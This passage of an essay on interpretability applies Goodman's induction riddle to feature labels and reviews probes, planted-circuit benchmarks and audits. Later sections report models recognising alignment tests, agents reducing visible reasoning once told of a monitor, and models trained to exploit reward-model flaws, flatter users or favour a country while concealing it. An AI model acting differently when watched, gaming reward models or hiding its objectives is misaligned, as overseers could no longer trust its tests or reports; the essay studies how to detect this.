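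Williams and colleagues question whether a network has "its own" features in this sense. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues think different ways of dividing up a network may likewise suit different purposes. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The choice between "blue square" and "blue" plus "square" may then be partly a matter of convenience. Researchers could still reject an explanation if its predictions or the interventions based on it failed.

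Interpretability researchers disagree about how deeply they need to understand networks. According to *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda favours judging progress by practical results even when understanding is partial, while Leo Gao defends a longer search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because deeper understanding should carry over when models change. Gao's position includes a testable prediction. If simplicity and unification are signs of deeper understanding, simpler and more unified explanations should do better in situations that their authors did not consider.

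### Does a virtue predict success on new tests?

To test whether simplicity is such a sign, researchers could collect pairs of rival explanations that fit the existing data equally well, each pair from a different network. They would choose a language and a measure of length, and score every explanation before running any new experiments. For each pair, they would then run an intervention for which the rivals predict different results, and count how often the simpler explanation predicts the result correctly.

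If simplicity carried no information, the simpler explanation would win about half the time. In 100 independent pairs, a split at least as uneven as 61 to 39 would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. The measure of simplicity must be fixed in advance, because someone who could choose afterwards between counting heads, connections and words would probably find one that worked. The same design could test unification or hard-to-varyness, but not fruitfulness, because fruitfulness is defined as success on new data, which is the outcome being predicted.

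Simple explanations might also win because they are vague. For example, "This head has something to do with names" is short and will rarely be wrong. To avoid favoring vague explanations, researchers should require each explanation to assign a probability to every possible result, then score it by the probability it gave to the result that occurred. A vague explanation spreads its probability over many results, so it scores lower than a precise explanation that is right.

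In networks with planted mechanisms, researchers could check the simpler explanation against the known mechanism as well as against new results. They would still need to vary the tests. If simpler explanations did better in tests that all used short English sentences, that would be weak evidence that they would also do better on French text or computer code.

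## Why might an explanation that fits every tested input fail on the next?

Researchers can test an explanation on only a finite number of inputs, but they usually want it to hold for untested inputs too. Drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones is called induction. Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about what justifies induction, and one twentieth-century version of the problem applies unusually well to neural networks.

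### The old riddle and the new one

David Hume argued in 1739 that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. The sun has risen every day so far, but it doesn't logically follow that it will rise tomorrow. Defending such predictions on the grounds that they have usually come true would be rule-circular, because the defense itself relies on inferring the future from the past.

Scorzato (2025) explains in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that Nelson Goodman accepted that nobody can justify predictions in the way Hume asked for. Goodman asked instead why people treat some generalisations as legitimate conjectures and dismiss others that have exactly the same evidence behind them.

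The invented colour word "grue" is defined using some future time t. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. No object has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first statement implies that an emerald first dug up after t will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

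Everybody expects the next emerald to be green. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that their observed instances give good reason to expect more of the same, but this label doesn't explain what makes them different from "grue". The definition of "grue" (green if someone observes the object before t, and blue otherwise) mentions a time and combines two ordinary colours, but Goodman argued that this depends on which words one starts with. He defined "bleen" as blue if someone observes the object before t, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if someone observes it before t, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the contrived word that mentions a time. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts that Goodman's other attempts to single out "grue" by its definition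 failed for the same reason.

More emeralds don't help. Any observation E made before t is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and

P(green | E) / P(grue | E) = P(green) / P(grue).

Observing a million green emeralds doesn't change the relative odds of "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" (green if first observed before some future date, blue otherwise), because both hypotheses predict those observations equally well. Any reason to be more confident in "green" must come from something other than its fit to the observations.

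### The same riddle for a feature

Suppose a researcher runs a language model on 10,000 documents and finds that one SAE feature is active only on the French ones. The label "active on French text" fits these observations. So does "active on fregal text", where "fregal" means French in the sampled documents and legal elsewhere. If "lench" means legal in the sampled documents and French elsewhere, then French text is whatever is fregal in the sample and lench outside it, so definitions alone don't make either label more basic.

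Testing the feature on new documents can refute the fregal label, but another label that switches only after those documents will fit every input tested so far. However many of these labels researchers refute, others will still fit all the tested inputs.

Random sampling partly solves this problem. If a researcher chooses the label "French text" before drawing 3,000 documents at random from a large collection, and then finds no exceptions, the label gains real support. If a share p of the collection were exceptions, the chance of drawing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p is 0.1% or more. The researcher can be fairly confident that the label fails on at most one document in 1,000. The fregal label gets no such support because it is defined in terms of the sample, so nobody could have stated it before the draw.

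This assurance covers only the collection that was sampled. If the researcher sampled web pages and the model's users send chat messages, the sample supports "French on web pages and legal text in chats" as well as it supports "French", and somebody could have stated the longer label in advance. Real rival explanations tend to differ at boundaries like this one, between kinds of text, prompt formats or lengths, and many are much more plausible than "fregal".

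One objection is that explaining a network doesn't seem to require induction. We can't examine undiscovered emeralds, but anyone with a network's weights can calculate what a feature will do on any text.

Researchers can check an explanation on any single prompt, but they can't check it on every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible prompts of just ten tokens. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe. A label like "French text" is a claim about all of these prompts and longer ones too. Nobody knows how to prove most claims about large models from the weights, so researchers must infer them from a tiny sample of prompts.

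Researchers can test rival labels for part of a network sooner than the mineralogist in Nelson Goodman's puzzle, who must wait until time t to test whether emeralds are green or "grue" (green if first examined before t, blue otherwise). The hard part is thinking of the right rival labels. Once researchers have a specific one, they can write a prompt on which it disagrees with the original label and run it the same day.

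### Labels that changed with the data

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of this failure in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For neurons in BERT's final layer, they listed the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly in each of four text collections, which held 624,712 sentences in total. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. Those from novels described people taking things out, such as a business card from a pocket. Anyone who had looked at only one collection could have given this neuron a confident label that failed on the others.

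Two people looked for a pattern in each list without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists for neurons (80%) but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences, so imagination alone doesn't explain the patterns. However, both also found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions in the activation space. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

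Bolukbasi and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and nearby sentences in that space tend to be alike. The ten sentences furthest along any direction within one collection are therefore likely to have something in common, whatever the direction represents.

Some patterns did hold across collections. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron–token pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Some directions in BERT therefore have a similar meaning across collections, but a researcher with only one collection would have trouble telling them from the rest.

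Varied data makes this illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results are less prone to the illusion because the neurons were chosen for their link to predicting one particular token, and their top examples came from at least two parts of a diverse text collection. It concedes that the illusion could still occur. Varied data rules out a competing explanation only if the two explanations predict different results for some input in that data.

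A recent example is even closer to Goodman's. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, and concluded that the model represents the difference internally. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary prompts in benchmark formats such as multiple choice, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether a prompt looks like a benchmark, which gives the right answer as long as the evaluations in the data are the prompts that do.

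Training the probe on paired prompts, in which format was no longer tied to purpose, cut this error to 7.2%. But neither probe classified prompts from two well-known safety test sets as evaluations. The better probe may still track something narrower than "evaluation", or the model may not treat those prompts as tests, and the probe's output can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Roles that did not transfer

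Claims about a component's role can fail in the same way. Quirke, whose work on adding and subtracting times showed the value of a control, stress-tested attention heads more broadly, using up to four tests in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and times, and factual recall served as the control.

| Test | What Quirke did | Result |
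|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set heads' outputs to zero and checked whether one task suffered more than the others | 13 of 18 combinations of model and task had a clearly selective group of five heads |
| Decoding | Trained probes to read the kind of task from the selected heads | 76–93% accuracy |
| Repair | Removed heads, then restored their normal activations at the prompt's tokens | Between 82% and 104% of the damage repaired in eight cases chosen for the next test |
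| Transfer | Moved the activations into a matching prompt that asked for a different operation | No clean transfer in any of the eight cases |

To pass the last test, the transplanted activations had to make the model prefer the answer for the operation they came from. They also had to do this better than control activations, which came from prompts with the same operation or the same answer. In five cases, the score for the transplanted operation's answer fell or hardly moved. In the other three, it rose, but so did the scores in the controls.

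The first three tests all kept the activations in prompts for the original operation. "This head carries the instruction to add" and "this head maintains something that these addition prompts need" predict the same results in those prompts. Their predictions differ only when the activation moves to a new prompt. Quirke's result is good evidence that an explanation can pass the first three tests and still fail the fourth.

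It is weaker evidence that no head carries a portable instruction. The eight cases come from five combinations of model and task, and some are groups that include heads also tested alone. The full transfer test covered roughly 8 of the 15 possible combinations. Each task had only 25 prompts with fixed templates. Other components or larger groups of heads might carry the instruction instead. A head could also carry it in a form that works only alongside the other activations in its own prompt.

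Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a portable instruction. Adding a known task direction to a prompt that left the task unclear raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. But the same direction never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite, and the head experiments required something closer to such an override. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, an override worked in one training run, with 94% success compared with 33% for the best control. The other two runs were inconclusive because they never formed a strong signal to transfer. Quirke therefore does not treat the failed transfers as proof that a portable instruction is absent.

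### Models that recognise tests

Goodman's riddle seems artificial partly because an emerald cannot detect whether anyone has examined it, but a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first anecdote of this to Claude 3 Opus, which speculated during a task that someone had inserted a piece of text as a joke or a test. Developers have since documented the same ability in several recent models.

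In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute warned that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of its findings was that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

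A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. There is also no comparable figure for ordinary use. If the model raises the same question in nearly all real conversations, the tests are typical in this respect. But there are signs that being watched can change a model's behavior. The same news report describes an OpenAI finding that AI agents write noticeably less reasoning once told about a monitor.

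An explanation can fail on new inputs because of how the tested inputs were sampled. Suppose every prompt in a sample is a test prompt and the model detects this. "Active when the model is about to refuse" and "active when the model is about to refuse in what looks like a test" then fit the same activations. The second label resembles "grue", except that the signs of a test are in the network's input, so the network could compute what the label describes. A circuit found on such a sample might also leave out components that matter only when nothing suggests a test.

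Adding more prompts of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations. If the model raises the possibility that it is being tested in 96% of runs, a sample of 1,000 contains only 40 in which it doesn't, and those 40 may be unusual in other ways. It would be better to include real conversations, or to change the signs of a test while leaving the rest of the prompt alone. Asking the model whether it is in a test is less useful because, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* points out, the question itself suggests a test.

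Nobody has a good measure of how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. Anthropic reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge model flagged a concrete choice as shaped by awareness of a test, based on internal readouts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior. The figures also depend on interpreting the readouts correctly. If the readouts track the format of a benchmark, as the standard probe did, the figures could include cases where the model wasn't aware of a test.

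### Familiar words and natural kinds

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, which *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes as a predicate's history of successful use in past projections. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, so on his account "green" is the better predicate for new predictions. Buckner calls Goodman's conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since for all we know that history is an accident.

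Librarians and translators have used the category "French text" for centuries, so it is well entrenched for describing documents. But the researcher is using it to predict when a feature will be active, and it has only a short record for that purpose. More generally, the long use of human words to describe the world does not show that they fit the inside of a network.

Entrenchment can support a feature label only if labels of the same kind, found by the same method, have a record of holding up on new kinds of input. Researchers could build such a record by taking, say, 200 features that they had labelled with the name of a language after looking at web pages, testing the labels on poems, chats and code comments, and publishing how many held up. The BERT study amounts to an early record for labels based on the top ten examples in one collection, and those labels held up poorly.

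W. V. Quine tried to explain why some predicates deserve their entrenchment. In Buckner's account, Quine held that evolution shaped people to notice similarities worth noticing. Green things look alike to us because recognising them helped our ancestors survive, which gives us some reason, though not a conclusive one, to trust our sense of which things belong together. He expected mature sciences to gradually replace everyday similarity with whatever their best theories needed.

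This support would extend to a feature label only if the network had learned to group texts much as people do. There is some reason to expect overlap, since people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and treating French passages alike should help a model predict the next word. But training rewards any grouping that improves prediction, including groupings by page template or level of formality. To test whether the network's grouping matches the label, researchers could try French that looks nothing like the sample, such as medieval verse or text messages without accents.

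### Regularities that people cannot see

The network's groupings may not match any human word. Buckner argues for this possibility using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a famous case, a change too small for people to see made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers assumed such mistakes came from fitting noise in the training data.

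Buckner recounts that Ilyas and colleagues (2019) trained networks only on adversarial images, and the networks still did well on new, natural images. When the researchers removed the features responsible from the training data, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. The features therefore carry useful information about real pictures, even though people can't see them.

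Buckner suggests that some similarities people don't perceive may be real regularities available only to an "alien" kind of perception. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks drab to people may look striking to a bird. Quine's argument gives people a reason to trust the similarities they perceive, but it doesn't rule out that other similarities are also projectible (reliable for predicting new cases).

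The other possibility is that these features are artefacts of how the network processes its input. A lens flare, for example, indicates where the light in a photograph came from but isn't part of the scene. Buckner used to get visual migraines on one cycling route in Germany, where the sun flickered through the trees. For a while, the migraine's jagged pattern perfectly predicted the presence of that forest, but treating the migraine with medicine would not have changed the trees. Buckner proposes such interventions as one way to identify artefacts, and leaves open how many of the networks' invisible features are artefacts.

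If a network does use alien regularities, human labels can fit every tested input and still fail on later ones, as "grue" does. Suppose a feature tracks a property that has no name but coincides with French in the sampled documents. The label "French text" will then fail on new inputs where the two don't coincide. Joshi and colleagues warn against projecting human concepts onto alien structure, and suggest that some of it may need new words. They compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetised, which a magnet would reveal. Similarly, what researchers can learn about a representation depends on which tests they run on it.

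This is only a possibility for language models, since Buckner's evidence comes from image classifiers. Even in image classifiers, the features may be less alien than they seem. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed what label a computer would give to images that looked like nonsense, and did well above chance for most of the images.

### Simplicity and measurement

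How simple a label looks depends on the words available. "French text" looks simpler than "French text in the sampled documents and legal text elsewhere", but someone who has the word "fregal" needs only one word for the second label. Scorzato gives a general version of this trick. Define a symbol Ξ so that Ξ = 0 exactly when everything a theory assumes is true. Any theory can then be written as a single short equation, so counting assumptions no longer separates good theories from bad ones, and neither does counting ad hoc additions.

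Scorzato's solution is to make every theory state which quantities people can measure directly. A direct measurement must give a central value and an unbroken range of error, such as 5 ± 0.2. Anyone can write a theory as Ξ = 0, but that doesn't mean they can measure Ξ this way. Scorzato argues that physical laws prevent anyone from measuring grue this way at time t. A theory's complexity is then the complexity of its simplest formulation that preserves which quantities people can measure and how precisely they can measure them.

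To apply this to a feature label, researchers would first have to specify what they can measure about a text. If they can measure vocabulary, spelling and grammar, they can define "French" in those terms. To define "fregal", they would need that definition, another for legal text and a list of the 10,000 sampled documents, which is a decent reason to prefer "French". This doesn't help with the rival labels that caused trouble in practice, because "looks like a benchmark" is no more complicated than "is an evaluation" and is probably easier to measure. It is also unclear what an unbroken range of error would mean for text, which changes in discrete steps.

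Scorzato seeks a general rule that describes which theories scientists accept, but does not promise that simpler theories will make better predictions, since that would require solving Hume's problem of induction. Even if the rule is right, it explains why researchers choose the label "French" but does not show that the next French document will activate the feature.

### Causes that stay the same

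A different approach is to ask what makes a feature active, and whether the same cause will operate on new inputs. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability specifies when experiments in one setting, combined with observations in another, are enough to work out a causal effect in the second. In a simple case, the settings differ only in how common each kind of input is. Then

effect in the new setting = Σ (effect on inputs of kind z) × (share of kind z in the new setting),

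where the sum runs over all kinds z. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablating a head lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on short prompts and by 5 on long ones. If 80% of the test prompts are short, the average drop in the tests is 25 points. If only 10% of users' prompts are short, the drop in real use should be 7.5 points.

The calculation assumes that the effect on each kind of input is the same in both settings, and it requires tests on every kind that users will send. If the model classifies every sampled prompt as a possible test, the formula has no measured effect for prompts that it would not classify that way, and reweighting the sample cannot supply one.

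A new input can activate different parts of a network's mechanism, so an effect measured on one kind of prompt may disappear on another. Fixed weights help, because the mechanism itself stays the same from one input to the next, but they do not rule out this kind of failure.

To justify applying a label to new texts, researchers would have to list the differences between the tested and new texts that might affect the feature. For a feature labelled "French text", these could include accents, genre, length and format. The researchers would then vary each of these separately, or explain from what they know of the mechanism why it shouldn't matter. This replaces a vague trust in similarity with specific assumptions that others can challenge, but it doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, because someone still has to decide which differences to list.

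Nobody has yet shown how well this works for networks. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stopped working when researchers paraphrased the prompt, and they attribute such failures to unexamined assumptions about transport. They leave open whether the theory can predict, before an edit, which prompts the edit will work on.

### Projecting in several steps

Reynolds's July 2026 paper applies Goodman's riddle to AI benchmarks without relying on any single criterion. A model's success on a set of legal questions could show "general legal reasoning", skill at "answering supplied-text legal questions", or an ability to recognise patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions may predict the same results on every question in the benchmark but different results when a lawyer asks for research into current law. Adding more questions written by the same rules may not distinguish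 between them.

Reynolds concludes that only a particular inference, from certain results to certain new cases under stated conditions, can be projectible, not a benchmark in general. Evidence for the inference can come from sampling the new cases, deliberately varying features that might matter, knowing why some differences are harmless, or repeating the test in a new setting. The same applies to feature labels. For example, it might be safe to project the label "active on French text" to next week's web pages but not to chat messages.

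People often need several steps, and the whole chain can still fail when there is good evidence for each one. Reynolds proposes comparing the end of one step with the start of the next in five respects. Suppose a company wants to use the feature that researchers labelled to count its French-speaking customers.

| | Where researchers tested the label | Where the company wants to use it |
|---|---|---|
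| Object | A feature in one version of the model | The same feature after further training |
| Population | Web pages | Customers' messages |
| Conditions | Documents on their own | Conversations that begin with the company's instructions |
| Outcome | Whether the feature is active | Whether the customer speaks French |
| Period | Last year | Next year |

Every row contains a gap that needs its own evidence, and these gaps matter in practice. For example, Reynolds cites companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on an authoritative database. An evaluation later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to two of the tools.

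A chain can fail even when all five rows match. In one of Reynolds's examples, AI systems with higher benchmark scores make fewer mistakes in legal drafts, and lawyers catch 90% of the mistakes overall. Combining these figures to predict the quality of the final documents could still give the wrong answer, because the best systems' mistakes may be unusually hard to spot, so lawyers would catch a smaller share of them.

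Combining a test of a feature's label with a test of its effects can be similarly misleading. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, of which 900 are French, and ablating it changes the model's prediction on 100 of them. The label is right for 90% of the active tokens and the feature clearly affects the output, yet the model may not use the feature to process French. The changed predictions could all be on the 100 tokens that aren't French, in which case the feature's activity on French text changes none of the model's predictions. Researchers would have to report the ablation's effects separately for tokens that fit the label and tokens that don't to find this out.

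## What can known mechanisms and independent methods add?

In an ordinary network, researchers can't look up whether a label or a circuit is correct. They can partly address this by testing their methods on networks with a planted ground truth, meaning a mechanism that somebody deliberately built or trained into the network, and by comparing methods that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. With planted mechanisms, they could measure how often a method accepts a false explanation. The no-miracles argument depends on this rate, which researchers can't calculate from published successes. It is harder to show that the rate also holds for ordinary models.

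### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language that contains only operations a transformer can perform. The compiler turns operations that change the value at each position separately into MLPs, and operations that select positions and average their values into attention heads.

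One program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". Given "xacx", it marks each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the operations and how they depend on one another.
2. Work out every value that each operation could produce.
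3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weights.

The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running share. One MLP layer and one attention head perform the whole computation, so anyone can run an interpretability method on the network and compare the result with the program.

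Trained networks are much messier than compiled ones, in which most weights are zero and variables never share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training them to squeeze the same variables into fewer dimensions. The "x" network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original had a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the position as the size of a single number. The original program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for a method.

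### Training a network to use a chosen circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to implement circuits chosen in advance. They assigned each step of a circuit to a component, such as an attention head. During training, they replaced that component's activation with its activation on another input, made the matching change in the circuit, and penalised the network if its output differed from the circuit's.

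This isn't enough, because the remaining components may do some of the work. In one of their examples, a network with three nodes computes 3x + 2 perfectly, and the node assigned to the circuit responds correctly to patches, but the other two nodes also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they patch a component outside the circuit:

loss = errors on the task + mismatches when patching the circuit + w × changes when patching other components,

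where w sets the strength of the extra penalty. They trained each of their main networks until it passed both patching tests on every validation example. The collection contains 86 networks, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit.

These networks resemble ordinarily trained networks more closely than compiled ones do. Their weights have a similar distribution to those of ordinarily trained networks, and the search method ACDC behaves more similarly on the two. But the training guarantees the circuit only as measured by patching. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead, components outside the circuit did affect the output. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. A milder possible explanation is that a component outside the circuit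 supplies a constant that the network relies on, much like Yavuz's neurons in the capitals study. The extra penalty allows this because it applies only to changes in the output.

The way researchers plant a circuit can also favour some search methods. On 16 of the networks, ACDC did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison using circuits people had analysed by hand found no significant difference. Subnetwork probing uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every patching test. ACDC's advantage may therefore partly reflect how they planted the circuits. However, another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients don't make every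 such method perform poorly.

A big advantage of planted circuits over faithfulness scores is that each component's role is known, as well as its location. A method that swapped the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition" would therefore score lower. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to create a benchmark for AI agents that explain circuits, and notes that earlier circuit benchmarks scored only whether a method found the right components.

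### A benchmark that mostly lacks an answer key

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a common set of tasks, including indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. It uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and a fifth model with a planted circuit.

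In the circuit track, each method ranks a model's components or connections by importance. The researchers then build circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking and calculate

f(C) = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)],

where F is the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. One of their two scores is the average distance between f and 1 across circuit sizes,

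error = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

where Cₖ contains a share k of the connections. A method whose circuits recovered 90% of the logit difference at every size would have an error of 0.1. The most successful methods overall were versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what patching each connection would do. This is much faster than patching connections one at a time.

A low error shows that a circuit behaves like the model, but only comparison with the planted circuit can show whether it contains the right connections. For the model with the planted circuit, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen connection in that circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. The table compares the two scores on indirect object identification. "Counterfactual" values come from running the model on a matching prompt with something changed, such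 as the names.

| Method | Error on GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Score on the planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same with a more careful gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Patching every connection had the lowest error on GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The method is slow, so they may have used too few examples, and the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

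The two simpler versions of attribution patching are more directly relevant to circularity. On GPT-2 small, using counterfactual values gave a far lower error than using mean values. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the evaluation also uses counterfactual values, so the search resembles the test. On the planted circuit, mean values did slightly better. These results come from different models and there is only one planted circuit, so they don't prove that the lower error was an artefact of this similarity. But they are a good reason not to treat the error as a measure of whether a method finds the right connections.

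The other track tests whether methods can find a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Its main score is interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best overall, as expected, because it trains its directions to maximise that score on other examples. Comparing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with standard dimensions, the individual numbers in an activation vector, is fairer because the researchers trained the same kind of mask to choose the features or dimensions that best matched the variable.

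| Variable and model | Standard dimensions | SAE features | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: the answer, Gemma-2 2B | 89% | 76% | 95% |
| Multiple choice: its position, Gemma-2 2B | 56% | 48% | 79% |
| Science question: the answer, Llama-3.1 8B | 85% | 74% | 88% |
| A city's continent, Gemma-2 2B | 63% | 64% | 75% |
| Whether to carry a one in addition, Gemma-2 2B | 33% | 32% | 31% |

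These scores are averages over layers. The SAE features were no better than the standard dimensions, and often worse. This is a setback for the idea that SAEs find the units a model computes with, though the test covered only a few variables and used SAEs that other groups had already trained. It is also unclear whether the models use the proposed variables. The scores for carrying a one in Gemma-2 are at chance level, perhaps because the model adds numbers in some other way.

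*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later entries improved some of these results. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the best circuit entries had an error of 0.02, which is lower than attribution patching's 0.03 but only matches patching every connection. One of these entries did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with an error of 0.45 against 0.09 for the best existing method. None of the new circuit entries has a score on the planted circuit, so nobody can tell whether the gains come from finding the right connections.

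In the other track, two non-linear extensions of distributed alignment search raised the average score for locating a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. The entrants also tested one of the extensions on carrying a one in arithmetic, where it did no better than the original method. Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues' work on non-linear maps, warn that such a method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls.

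### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant an objective in a large language model and ask people who don't know the objective to investigate the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes extra credit for containing chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for hiding that it did so. The model also began to exploit the other five, along with new flaws described in its prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned the general objective of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

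Four teams then looked for the cause of the model's odd behaviour.

| Team | Training data? | Used the model's internals? | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes, with SAEs | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes, with SAEs | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | No | No | Failed | More than 70 |

Team 3 got the model to mention reward models and was about to search the training data for that phrase when it found one of the invented documents through a different search. The team's success shows that the task didn't require access to the model's internals. Team 4 lacked both the internals and the data, so its failure can't show which of them mattered.

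Team 1's time is also less impressive than it looks, because it is the fastest result from a larger group. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs, but they split it in two after one member found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake.

Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for text with a similar meaning could replace the SAE in Team 1's solution. With Team 1's prompt as the query, the search ranked one of the invented documents 20th, without using the audited model. SAEs had an advantage when the researchers started from examples of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, because text search usually failed on these. But the researchers already knew the answer when they made this comparison, and a blind team might not have tried the right examples.

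With only four teams, it is hard to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent that could repeat its investigations. They produced 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, in four ways. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation.

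The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations when it could only chat with the models. The best tools were purely behavioural and used a helper model to write many varied prompts. The most successful one raised the success rate to 58.0%. The effect of the five tools that used the models' internals depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to conceal it.

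| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations of it | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | About 0 |
| Documents describing it | The same, plus penalties for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations of it | The same, plus penalties for confessing | −3.8 points |

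Internal tools sometimes helped a lot. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in 8 when it also had an SAE. But two behavioural tools succeeded in 15. A tool can also distract the agent. One internal tool, designed to make models more honest, often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

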